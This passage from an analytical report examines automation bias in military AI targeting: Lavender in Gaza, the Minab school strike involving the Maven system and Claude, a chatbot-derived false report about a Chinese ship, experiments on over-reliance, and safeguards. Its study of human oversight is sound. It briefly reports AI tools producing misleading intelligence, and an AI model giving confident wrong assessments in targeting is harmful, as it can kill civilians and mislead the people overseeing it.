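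Later publications can make the evidence look stronger than it is. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of AI and authoritarianism, lists "a 10% identification error margin" among Lavender's features, as if someone had measured it publicly. But *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that outsiders cannot fully judge such claims without access to the military's systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools used in Gaza and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. It drew on this work in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing urging governments to protect civilians from the risks of military AI.

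Legal scholars have asked whether such a process would be lawful. Andersin (2025), in *The use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the law of targeting*, considers the duty to take feasible precautions, which include verifying that a target is a military one. According to Altiorem's summary of the article, complying with that duty means slowing decisions down and reviewing them thoroughly, and commanders remain responsible whatever the software recommends. Woodcock and Rehak argue that using Lavender leads to systematic violations. These arguments explain why an average accuracy of 90 per cent is not enough to justify targeting any particular person on the list. But they can't establish how long officers spent on each name, and their conclusions about what happened in Gaza depend on the reliability of the testimony.

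It is also debatable whether the officers showed automation bias, although *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites Lavender in a discussion of it. The officers knew about the 10 per cent error rate, and one said that "mistakes were treated statistically". They do not seem to have assumed that the software was working correctly, or overlooked contrary evidence on a screen. On their account, the army had decided in advance how many mistakes to tolerate and had told them to treat the list much like an order. If so, the deference was mainly a policy, and the person most responsible for it was whoever approved the list for general use after the sample.

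If the testimony is accurate, the approvals as a group meet all four tests. Some names were wrong. Officers could at least reject a target who was not a man, but they left everything else unchecked. B. said that people who had been given a militant's phone "often" died with their families as a result. Nobody has publicly documented all four for a particular death. An investigator would need the person's score, the record of who approved the name and how, the strike log, and independent evidence of who the person was. The military holds the first three and has published no inquiry into the approvals. In its October 2026 reply, the military mentioned reviews of hundreds of incidents but did not say whether any had found that a man was wrongly marked.

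## The Minab school strike and the expectation that software would catch old data

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. An American intelligence database still listed the building as part of a naval base. The mistake was years old, and some of the staff preparing the strikes reportedly expected their software to flag it, whereas officers in Gaza reportedly approved names that new software had produced.

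### The strike and the number of dead

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school was already sending its pupils home because the war had begun. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths in war, found that many bereaved parents had heard about the closure half an hour or less before the attack. A teacher who survived said the first missile hit the school steps at about 11.16 a.m. and the second hit the building less than a minute later. According to a Red Crescent doctor, the principal moved a group of children to the prayer room after the first explosion, and the second missile hit that area.

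President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike. But ProPublica reported that the open-source research group Bellingcat had authenticated video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school. The United States is the only party to the conflict known to have Tomahawks. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. By late September the United States had not officially acknowledged responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

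Early reports in Iranian state media said at least 168 children and 14 teachers were killed, according to CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, while Iranian officials quoted by The New York Times (2026) gave a total of at least 175. In April Minab's prosecutor reduced the official total from 168 to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. State media may have mistaken the earlier total of 168 for the number of children.

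Airwars' count, updated in October, is at least 157 named people, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. This count and the prosecutor's are the most reliable because both come from lists of names and Airwars found independent sources for nearly everyone on the prosecutor's list.

### An old label and a lost note

The school building was once part of a base used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The New York Times found that it was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images also showed that the watchtowers near the building were gone, that it had three public entrances, and that play areas had been painted on the asphalt and the walls painted blue and pink. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, by the commentator Erfan (2026), reports that Bloomberg dated the completed walls and separate entrances to 2017.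 An image from 2018 showed a football pitch.

An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a digital tool that was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, identifies this database as MIDB. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

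The military had other chances to correct the entry besides the lost note. In a letter of 13 July, 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) cited press reports that the military had reviewed the site several more times without updating the database. Senator Tim Kaine, who signed that letter, asked in a separate one why the school had stayed on the list, and wrote that it "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" (Kaine (2026)). Repeated reviews can make an entry look well supported even if each reviewer relied on the one before.

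The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) then passed the old information to Central Command with a code that labelled the school building as a military target. Officers there used the information to create the strike coordinates. As at Shawali Kowt, the weapons seem to have hit the coordinates people gave them.

Officers should have caught the mistake at this stage. The New York Times reported that intelligence officers are expected to verify a target with another agency's imagery when DIA data are old. Central Command did review its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that a further check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence is optional. It is unclear whether anyone performed it. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable.

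In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence" and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible.

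### What Maven did

The Pentagon's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It combines satellite images, radar data and other intelligence in one program, where staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging. Maven can suggest targets, help staff rank them, and help match them with weapons and fuel, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), an article for the news site Semafor. Staff can now do in minutes work that used to take hours or days.

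Anthropic's Claude, a language model, scans and summarises documents for Maven. It is one part of a larger targeting system, as Defense One (2026) pointed out in correcting some early reports that treated Claude as the system itself. According to an article carried by Air Force Times, the system also drafts a legal justification for each strike. The article cites The Washington Post's report that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, helping American forces hit more than 1,000 targets.

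The Decoder reports that Claude "suggested roughly 1,000 targets on day one". Most accounts instead use that figure for the targets American forces struck, so it is not a reliable count of targets that software chose.

Sources also disagree about whether software put the school on the list. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* refers to "an AI-generated target list", although it also calls AI's role in the strike unclear. Albergotti's sources thought the compound probably came from a list the United States had compiled over decades. Their account fits the evidence better, because the database had classified the site as military before the analyst questioned it in 2019. But Maven could have moved an old entry into the plan for the first day, or ranked it highly. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) said it was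 unclear exactly how the military was using the system in Iran.

### A thousand targets in a day

Striking 1,000 targets in 24 hours means an average of one every 86 seconds. Admiral Cooper praised AI for finishing in seconds work that used to take hours or days, and said that a person always makes the final decision (Harding, 2026, *AI at war in Iran*).

The pace of the strikes does not by itself explain the mistake, because staff could check a fixed building long before anyone fired at it. If an analyst needs ten minutes to compare a recent satellite image with an older one and search for the site online, checking 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or a little over eight hours each for 20 analysts. Some targets contain many buildings, so the work could take several times longer, but 20 analysts would still finish in days.

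It is less clear how many days the staff had. The senators wrote that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. According to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's account, an order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February and left staff with far less time to finalise targets than in earlier conflicts. Both could be true if the target list grew late in the planning.

The military also had few people to do the checking. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the founding director of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. He still thought a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

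According to Erfan, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon staff who work on preventing civilian harm by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists teams that advise on the civilian environment among the safeguards American forces had added in recent years.

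At ten minutes per target, one person would need about four working weeks to check 1,000 targets, and a team of ten would need just over two working days. A full team might still have missed the school if it had looked only at the official database. But its job was to look for civilians near targets, such as those in a school next to a naval base.

### The unreleased review

The Pentagon has investigated the strike but not published its findings. It gave the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted a first version in April, according to Cohen's July CNN article, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Central Command then held on to that version. A US official told CNN that it was delayed because the failures went back years and involved many layers, so they needed further examination.

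Crust News writes that, according to an October Bloomberg report, Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would be published after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, although it had been nearly complete for months.

Public knowledge of the findings comes mainly from anonymous officials. Bloomberg published the fullest account in September, based on officials involved in the review. In Erfan's summary, they described three failures that compounded one another: outdated intelligence, the loss of civilian-harm staff, and too much reliance on AI under time pressure. As part of the third failure, some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not.

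Erfan's title goes further than this and says the Pentagon blamed AI for the strike. Reliance on AI was one of three failures, and it involved what people expected of the software as well as what the software did. The summary also leaves out how many people had this expectation, where they got it, and whether any of them handled the Minab target. This matters because the mistaken expectation would not have caused the strike if only people elsewhere in the headquarters had it.

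The review may also lack some evidence. After a notable strike, DIA analysts almost always examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence, but Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered this by early July. The US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace that step and that the two could not run at the same time, but one of Cohen's sources said commanders could have done both.

### Why silence looked like a check

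If Bloomberg's account is right, the staff made an omission error: Maven raised no alert, so they did not re-check the site. They mistakenly treated the lack of an alert as evidence that the data were sound, which it is only if the software would probably have raised one had something been wrong.

Let q be the share of listed targets that are mistakes, and d the probability that the software flags a mistake. Assume for simplicity that it never flags a correct target. The probability that an unflagged target is a mistake is then

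q × (1 − d) / (1 − q × d)

Suppose, as an invented example, that 1 target in 200 is a mistake. Staff who believe the software catches 90 per cent of mistakes will estimate that an unflagged target has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being a mistake. If the software does not look for such mistakes at all, the chance is still 1 in 200. In a list of 1,000 unflagged targets, the staff would expect at most one mistake, but there would be five on average.

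This differs from the omission errors in Skitka's flight experiments. Her students had some reason to expect an announcement because their aid announced most events correctly. No public account indicates that Maven had a record of catching stale intelligence before Minab. The staff may have misunderstood what the program was for, which is closer to the mode confusion on the USS John S. McCain than to trust built through experience. It would also be easier to correct, since a line on the screen stating that no automatic check had taken place would remove the ambiguity.

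Maven could have compared the database with the 2019 note only if it had access to both, and the public accounts do not establish that it had this access. A user could still reasonably assume that Maven compares different kinds of intelligence, because it combines many of them in one place.

Software that could have detected the new walls existed. Albergotti's sources said that human reviewers normally check targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and send any with anomalies for computer vision analysis, which can compare satellite images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone requested this analysis for Minab. If both accounts are accurate, some staff expected software to flag problems, but the software best able to find this one would run only after a person had flagged the target.

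### The warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed

CNN's reporting from July complicates the diagnosis. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays the claim of three CNN sources that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. According to the sources, senior commanders went ahead anyway, for what two of them called "expediency", and this contributed directly to the strike.

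These commanders would not have made an omission error, because they had received a correct warning. Algorithm aversion does not describe them well either, since the word "expediency" suggests they were in a hurry, not that they thought the warning was wrong.

Both accounts can be true. CNN's sources described warnings about the age of the data, which commanders saw. Bloomberg's described staff who expected Maven to find problems in the intelligence itself. These may have been different people using different programs, as neither CNN's article nor The New Arab identifies the platform that gave the warnings as Maven. If it was Maven, the claim that it raised no alert is true only in the sense that it did not warn that the building was a school, since it did warn that the information was old.

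Commanders also learn fairly little from a warning about old data if it appears on a large share of the list, because most military bases are still military bases ten years later. They could have been right that any one warning was probably unimportant and still wrong to ignore them all. Even if only 5 of 600 flagged targets had changed use, checking each for ten minutes would have found one such target for every 20 hours of work.

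### Human error or software

In March, officials told The New York Times that investigators had looked into AI models and other programs, but that the mistake was unlikely to have come from new technology and was probably a common human error. The newspaper compared the mistake with the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which killed three people. The CIA had wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified this.

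Albergotti's sources went further and blamed the people who compile target lists. They thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than human analysts. An internet search could have revealed the school, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

These accounts are limited because the officials were describing preliminary findings, before the investigating general had submitted anything, and some of Albergotti's sources were former officers explaining how targeting normally works. They mainly addressed whether AI had chosen or mislabelled the target, while the September account concerns whether people relied on software to check it. Human analysts could have left the wrong label in the database, and other people could have failed to question it because they expected software to catch the error.

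The 1999 Belgrade bombing is a strong reason not to overstate the role of AI, since planners then made much the same assumption about an agency staffed by people. It also suggests that replacing Maven with more traditional methods would not be enough to prevent similar errors. In both cases, planners passed on a label because they believed that checking it was the job of other people or of software.

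Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. The company may well be right in the narrow sense of software failure discussed in *Machine Failing*, because nobody has shown that Maven failed to do something its specifications required. In the broad sense, Maven could still have contributed if staff expected it to do more than those specifications required.

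The disagreement therefore depends largely on what Central Command's staff were entitled to expect from Maven. The contract, manuals and training courses are not public. If they promised that Maven would flag inconsistent intelligence, the staff had good reason to rely on it, and much of the fault would lie with whoever made the promise. If they made clear that users had to verify the data themselves, the fault would lie more with the staff and their commanders.

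### Software that re-checks the intelligence

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's summary of another Bloomberg report. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. The military also added more publicly available information to the process and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets.

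The upgrade fixes the kind of gap that the investigators described, and Erfan sees it as an implicit admission. That reading is too strong, because a company can add a missing safety feature without having promised it before. But the upgrade weakens Palantir's defence for the future. The company said the new functions find errors that "human review missed", so staff now have a much better reason to expect an alert than they had in February.

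Whether the software upgrade makes strikes safer depends on how human reviewers respond to it. Let h be the share of mistakes that people caught before the upgrade, and d the share that the new software catches. If people and the software miss mistakes independently, and people keep checking as before, the share of mistakes that gets through falls from 1 − h to (1 − h) × (1 − d). If people stop looking at unflagged targets, the share is 1 − d, so more mistakes get through than before whenever d is less than h.

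| Share caught by people (h) | Share caught by software (d) | Missed before the upgrade | Missed if people keep checking | Missed if people check only flagged targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% | 50% | 30% | 60% |

The figures are invented, and the public accounts of the upgrade give no detection rates. But the first row shows that some extra reliance can be harmless, or at least better than the old arrangement. The military could find out which row matches its situation by adding known mistakes to practice target lists and counting how many the software catches and how many the reviewers catch.

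The benefit will be smaller if Maven only rereads the database that misled the reviewers. Adding public information is probably the most useful change, because business listings and maps do not come from the DIA.

Maven cannot correct the official databases, so an analyst still has to transfer a discovery from one system to another, which is the step that failed in 2019. If CNN's sources are right, commanders in a hurry had also bypassed accurate warnings. More warnings will not help with that, and could make it worse if many are false alarms.

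### The Chinese ship

AI can also introduce new errors, as it reportedly did elsewhere in the same war. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military in the spring and claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept and board the ship. According to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026), an analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence on the cargo and had misidentified it, and officials found the mistake shortly before the planned operation.

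The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the account to four anonymous sources. Keating writes that one of them thought the incident had "almost started a war" and that military aircraft were already in the air. The incident is not a case under the four tests because nobody died.

Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias. If the chatbot misidentified the cargo and the analyst accepted its answer, that was a commission error, the opposite of what reportedly happened at Minab. But CNN did not establish exactly how the analyst used the AI. The analyst might have given it bad data or misread a correct answer.

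Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of its sources. Maven's new reviews could have the same problem if analysts see only a conclusion that a building is military and not the images behind it.

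Officials may have caught the error because the claim was so surprising. Very few ships carry parts for nuclear weapons, and boarding a Chinese one could have had grave consequences, so people had good reason to recheck the evidence. A Revolutionary Guards base on a list of Iranian military targets would have surprised nobody. But the public accounts do not explain how officials found the error, so it is unclear whether a routine check worked or someone happened to ask the right question.

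## Experiments with officers, cadets and the public

The incidents in Iraq, Gaza and Iran came to light because people died. Nobody keeps a record of the times an operator overruled a wrong label, so incidents can't show how often military staff rely too much on machines, or which staff do. In an experiment, researchers can decide when the machine is wrong and count every response, including those that overrule it. Experiments with military participants or military tasks have produced very different results, partly because researchers measure reliance differently.

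### Counting right and wrong advice separately

Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. An overall rate of agreement with a machine does not separate the two. For example, three operators might each review 1,000 labels from a computer that is wrong 1 per cent of the time.

| Operator | Labels accepted | Final answers right | Wrong labels accepted | Right labels rejected |
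|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 99% | 10 of 10 | 0 of 990 |
| Rejects only the wrong labels | 99% | 100% | 0 of 10 | 0 of 990 |
| Rejects the wrong labels and ten right ones | 98% | 99% | 0 of 10 | 10 of 990 |

The first two operators have almost the same figure in the "labels accepted" column because the computer is rarely wrong. The first and third are equally accurate overall, but the first would have fired at every aircraft that the computer mislabelled as a missile.

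In many experiments, people give their own answer, see advice, and can then change their answer. If the advice matches the first answer, keeping that answer reveals almost nothing about trust, so the useful evidence comes from disagreements. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of people looking for attacks on drones' computer systems, therefore measures how often people who start out wrong switch after receiving right advice, and how often people who start out right keep their answer after receiving wrong advice.

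### A little knowledge of AI

The largest experiment on a military task used members of the public. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The respondents had to decide whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to answer and some of the aircraft's features were hidden.

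In most rounds, respondents then read a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most. People who know nothing about a technology may fear it, while those who know a little may overestimate their understanding, a pattern called the Dunning-Kruger effect. The researchers combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into an index from 0 to 1. Their model predicted that people with the lowest score would switch after AI advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to a peak of 25 per cent, then fell to 16 per cent at the highest score.

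The curve supports their theory, but it is shallow and its upper end is uncertain. Under the published coefficients, the 16 per cent figure corresponds to an index of 1, which nobody reached. At 0.86, the highest score in the sample, the equation gives about 19 per cent, almost the same as for people with no background in AI. The position of the peak is also unclear. The raw averages peak near the mean score of 0.23, but the fitted curve peaks at about 0.42, which is higher than most respondents scored.

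A bigger problem is that the curve counts all switches, whether the advice was right or wrong. A fall from 25 to 16 per cent could mean that experts resisted bad advice or that they ignored good advice. Horowitz and Kahn provide better evidence by separately analysing people who did poorly in the practice rounds. Among those with little background in AI, about half of the analysed switches corrected a mistake and the rest introduced one, which is no better than switching at random. Among those with the most background, nearly 70 per cent corrected a mistake. Knowledge of AI therefore seems to have helped people choose when to follow the advice, at least if they were unsure of themselves.

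Respondents changed their answers more often for a human adviser than for an algorithm when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, but more often for the algorithm when the adviser was described as still in testing. People who had done well in the practice rounds were less willing to change their answers. Those with a perfect practice score switched after AI advice about 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got every practice round wrong.

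### West Point cadets

In May 2025 Horowitz, Kahn and Laura Resnick Samotin of the US Military Academy at West Point gave the same test to cadets there, and reported the results in *What is Human in Judgment*. They emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. For comparison, they took 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

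The researchers thought cadets might either over-rely on AI, because they train for fast-moving battles, or resist bad advice, because the academy teaches them about AI and its limits. They also expected cadets to reject good advice less often than the public would.

The researchers measured errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which respondents could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. They counted a switch to a wrong recommendation as automation bias and a failure to switch to a right one as algorithm aversion. Automation bias occurred in 3.9 per cent of the cadets' rounds and 9.0 per cent of the public's. Algorithm aversion was almost equal in the two groups, at 44.4 per cent for the cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public.

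The automation bias figures are low partly because the totals appear to include every easy round with AI advice, including the half or so in which the advice was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. Using only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent. The uncertainty ranges, 4.4 to 12.1 per cent and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent, do not overlap.

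A more serious problem is that the aversion figures appear to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. The paper acknowledges that confidence in a first answer can look like distrust of the machine, but people who agree with the machine have not rejected its advice.

The published counts allow a rough correction, assuming that half the recommendations were wrong and that people's first answers were right as often as in practice (77 per cent of the time for cadets and 52 per cent for the public).

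| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of all easy AI rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Gave up a right answer when wrong advice contradicted it (rough estimate) | 10% | 35% |
| Did not switch to right advice, as a share of all easy AI rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Kept a wrong answer when right advice contradicted it (rough estimate) | 50% | 80% |

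The estimates could be far off, because the main rounds were harder than the practice rounds. But they suggest that cadets may have been better at both accepting good advice and resisting bad advice, which does not show up in the published aversion figures. Aversion also looks much less dominant. The paper counts 229 cases of aversion among cadets and 20 of automation bias, but on these assumptions only about 30 of the 229 were refusals of advice that would have corrected a mistake.

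### Why the cadets did better

*What is Human in Judgment* suggests that military education and exposure to AI explain the difference between the cadets and the public. The cadets scored nearly twice as high as the public on knowledge of AI. They were more enthusiastic about its benefits, more worried about its dangers and less inclined to think it more accurate than people. They also paid more attention to how thoroughly the adviser was said to have been tested, switching in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the level of testing was high and 4.6 per cent when it was low. The public's rates were almost identical, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human made little difference to either group.

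The researchers acknowledge that they cannot prove this explanation, and their analysis gives it little direct support. After they accounted for participants' group, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice.

The cadets may simply have been better at recognising aircraft. The public scored 52 per cent in practice, hardly better than guessing between the two possible answers, and someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice. Practice scores did not predict automation bias in the researchers' model, but five rounds are a crude test of skill.

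The groups differed in other ways. The public came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, before chatbots became widespread, while the cadets took it in 2025. West Point also selects its students. To find out whether its teaching reduces over-reliance, researchers would have to test cadets before and after the relevant courses, or assign some of them to take the courses later.

Even if the teaching works, most military personnel have not had it. In Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), Horowitz said the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". Cadets are also several years away from the jobs held by the officers who planned strikes on Iran.

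### Serving personnel

*Black Box Warfare*, a much larger study with a more realistic system, tested a close replica of an AI decision-support system for military targeting in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Its abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion rather than the widely feared automation bias. The aversion was strongest when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

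This contrasts with the testimony about the use of Lavender in Gaza, in which intelligence officers described approving names in seconds. Both could be accurate. The officers described pressure from their superiors that is hard to recreate in an experiment, and those who checked names were not the only people assessing the danger to civilians.

People may refuse a recommendation for reasons other than distrust of the software. An officer may believe that the software has correctly identified a militant and still refuse because they think too many civilians would die. Researchers can separate distrust of the software from objections to the strike by presenting the same recommendation as coming from a human analyst and comparing the refusals.

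The US Navy has tested trained personnel on work closer to their own jobs. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, analysed data from 36 active-duty personnel who searched sonar images of the seabed for threats. An automated aid circled possible targets, and the participants accepted or rejected each circle. The aid missed some targets and circled some harmless objects, at rates similar to systems in service.

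When rested, the trained participants accepted 27 per cent of the false cues they saw and rejected 22 per cent of the correct ones, so over-reliance and under-reliance were about equally common. The aid did not measurably improve their work. They found 79.4 per cent of the main targets with it and 78.7 per cent without it.

The participants stayed awake for about 24 hours and repeated the task during the night and the next morning. By then, a model based on data from their wrist monitors rated most of them as impaired by fatigue. They accepted 23 per cent of false cues and rejected 19 per cent of correct ones, about the same as before, but their confidence predicted their accuracy less well and they trusted the aid less. Because the participants always did the tired sessions last, practice may have offset some of the effect of fatigue.

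Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied how much a familiar adviser influences people. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked in a simulated command centre with either a robot or a human assistant. They then faced a hypothetical choice between saving soldiers and saving civilians. After the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. The question had no correct answer, so the experiment does not measure over-reliance. But without the human comparison, readers could easily have mistaken the robot's influence for a special deference to machines.

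In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges what would make them trust AI in strategic decisions. Surveys like this are less informative about behaviour than experiments, because people don't always act as they say they would. For example, the airline pilots who shut down an engine on a false fire message had described a more careful approach than the one they took.

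### When people cannot check

Civilian participants in a simulated drone campaign deferred far more often than any of these military groups. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed them eight images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark. Participants had to remember the mark, then heard a robot's opinion and decided whether to fire a missile.

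The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed with them, the 135 laboratory participants reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time, and the 423 online participants did so 67 per cent of the time. In those rounds, accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 per cent online. The online participants rated the robot better at the task than themselves.

These figures are not directly comparable with the 9.0 per cent for the public in the aircraft test, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements. Counting the same way would raise the aircraft figure to perhaps 35 per cent, on the rough estimate above. The rest of the gap may reflect the task, since people in the easier aircraft rounds could compare the picture with a guide, whereas the drone participants had only a fading memory. Those who reversed their answers had been less confident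 to begin with.

Participants in the drone experiment never learned whether they or the robot had been right, so they could not discover that its advice was worthless. Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to resemble real target identification. But commanders sometimes have to act before anyone can confirm what a target is, and the result suggests that this kind of uncertainty makes a confident-sounding machine very persuasive.

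### Conditions the experiments leave out

Nobody in these experiments was in danger. A Patriot operator who wrongly rejects a missile warning may die, which is a strong reason to accept a doubtful one. But accepting a false warning may kill a friendly crew, so real danger could increase either kind of error.

The experiments also leave out command pressure. *What is Human in Judgment* notes that standard procedures might tell personnel to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, in which case the fault would lie with senior officers and not with an individual's bias. The paper argues that this fits Lavender better than the early accounts of officers having only seconds to decide. Citing a Washington Post investigation, it attributes the system's use to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. An experiment on individuals with no superiors can't test that explanation. Only the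 sonar study set out to test fatigue, which contributed to the USS John S. McCain collision.

The aircraft and drone tests required people to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas the crew that shot down the Tornado saw the missile symbol first. Forming an independent judgement is much harder after seeing the machine's answer, so these tests may understate over-reliance in service. The aircraft test also could not measure omission errors, because respondents never had to notice a problem that the machine had missed. It therefore cannot show whether cadets would have re-checked the Minab school when Maven raised no alert.

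The hardest limitation to remove is the high rate of machine error. The advice in the aircraft test was wrong about half the time, a far higher rate than that of any system an armed force would knowingly field. Experimenters need frequent errors to get enough data. If only 1 per cent of the advice had been wrong, the 236 cadets together would have seen about 20 wrong recommendations. But earlier laboratory studies found that people check less as they get used to a machine that performs consistently, and ten rounds with an unreliable adviser give them little chance to form that habit.

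## Safeguards and the evidence that they work

Researchers have tested several ways of reducing over-reliance, but mostly on students, pilots and doctors, and rarely on people operating weapons. Each safeguard suits a particular kind of failure, so one that might have saved the Tornado's crew could not have helped the children at Minab.

### Practice with a machine that fails

A reliable system fails so rarely that its operators may first see it fail in combat. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, tested whether operators could experience failures earlier, in training. Their 24 participants ran a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some saw the aid make mistakes during training, while others were only warned that it could. The researchers recorded how much of the necessary information participants looked up to verify each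 diagnosis.

Participants who had seen failures checked significantly more, though still not always enough. Those who later followed a wrong diagnosis had generally checked least. A warning alone seems a weak substitute for experience. This fits the results from Pakistan, where many of the doctors followed planted errors despite 20 hours of training.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that seeing an aid fail changed people's behaviour more than seeing it work, so showing operators a few well-chosen failures may help a lot. But some participants who followed wrong advice had looked at the contradictory information and either discounted it or failed to take it in, and training that only makes people look more often won't prevent this kind of error.

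These exercises mainly require simulator time and instructors who can keep inventing new failures. They could also teach operators too much distrust, like that of Echo Battery's leaders after the loss of the Hornet, so they need to include true warnings as well as false ones.

Airports continue this kind of practice on the job by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. Rare targets are easy to miss. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that volunteers missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 in 100 did. A headquarters could similarly plant known mistakes in a draft target list, as long as it reliably removed them afterwards. Planting a false missile on a live Patriot screen would be too dangerous, because the crew might fire at it.

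### Showing doubt, age and changes of state

An operator who knows only that a system is usually right can't tell which outputs need checking. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave 30 instructor pilots an aid for dealing with ice on a simulated aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw its confidence level at each moment. The second group had fewer stalls caused by ice and was more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working.

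Showing operators the system's confidence would help with ambiguous tracks, but only if that confidence is a good guide to the system's accuracy. The Tornado met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so a display based on those criteria might have shown high confidence in the wrong label.

The age of data and the state of equipment are easier to display accurately, because they are facts, not estimates. A date beside the Minab coordinates could have shown staff when someone had last verified the building's use. At Shawali Kowt, a label reading "own position" might have been enough. On the Vincennes, the climb indicator that Admiral Crowe later recommended might have helped.

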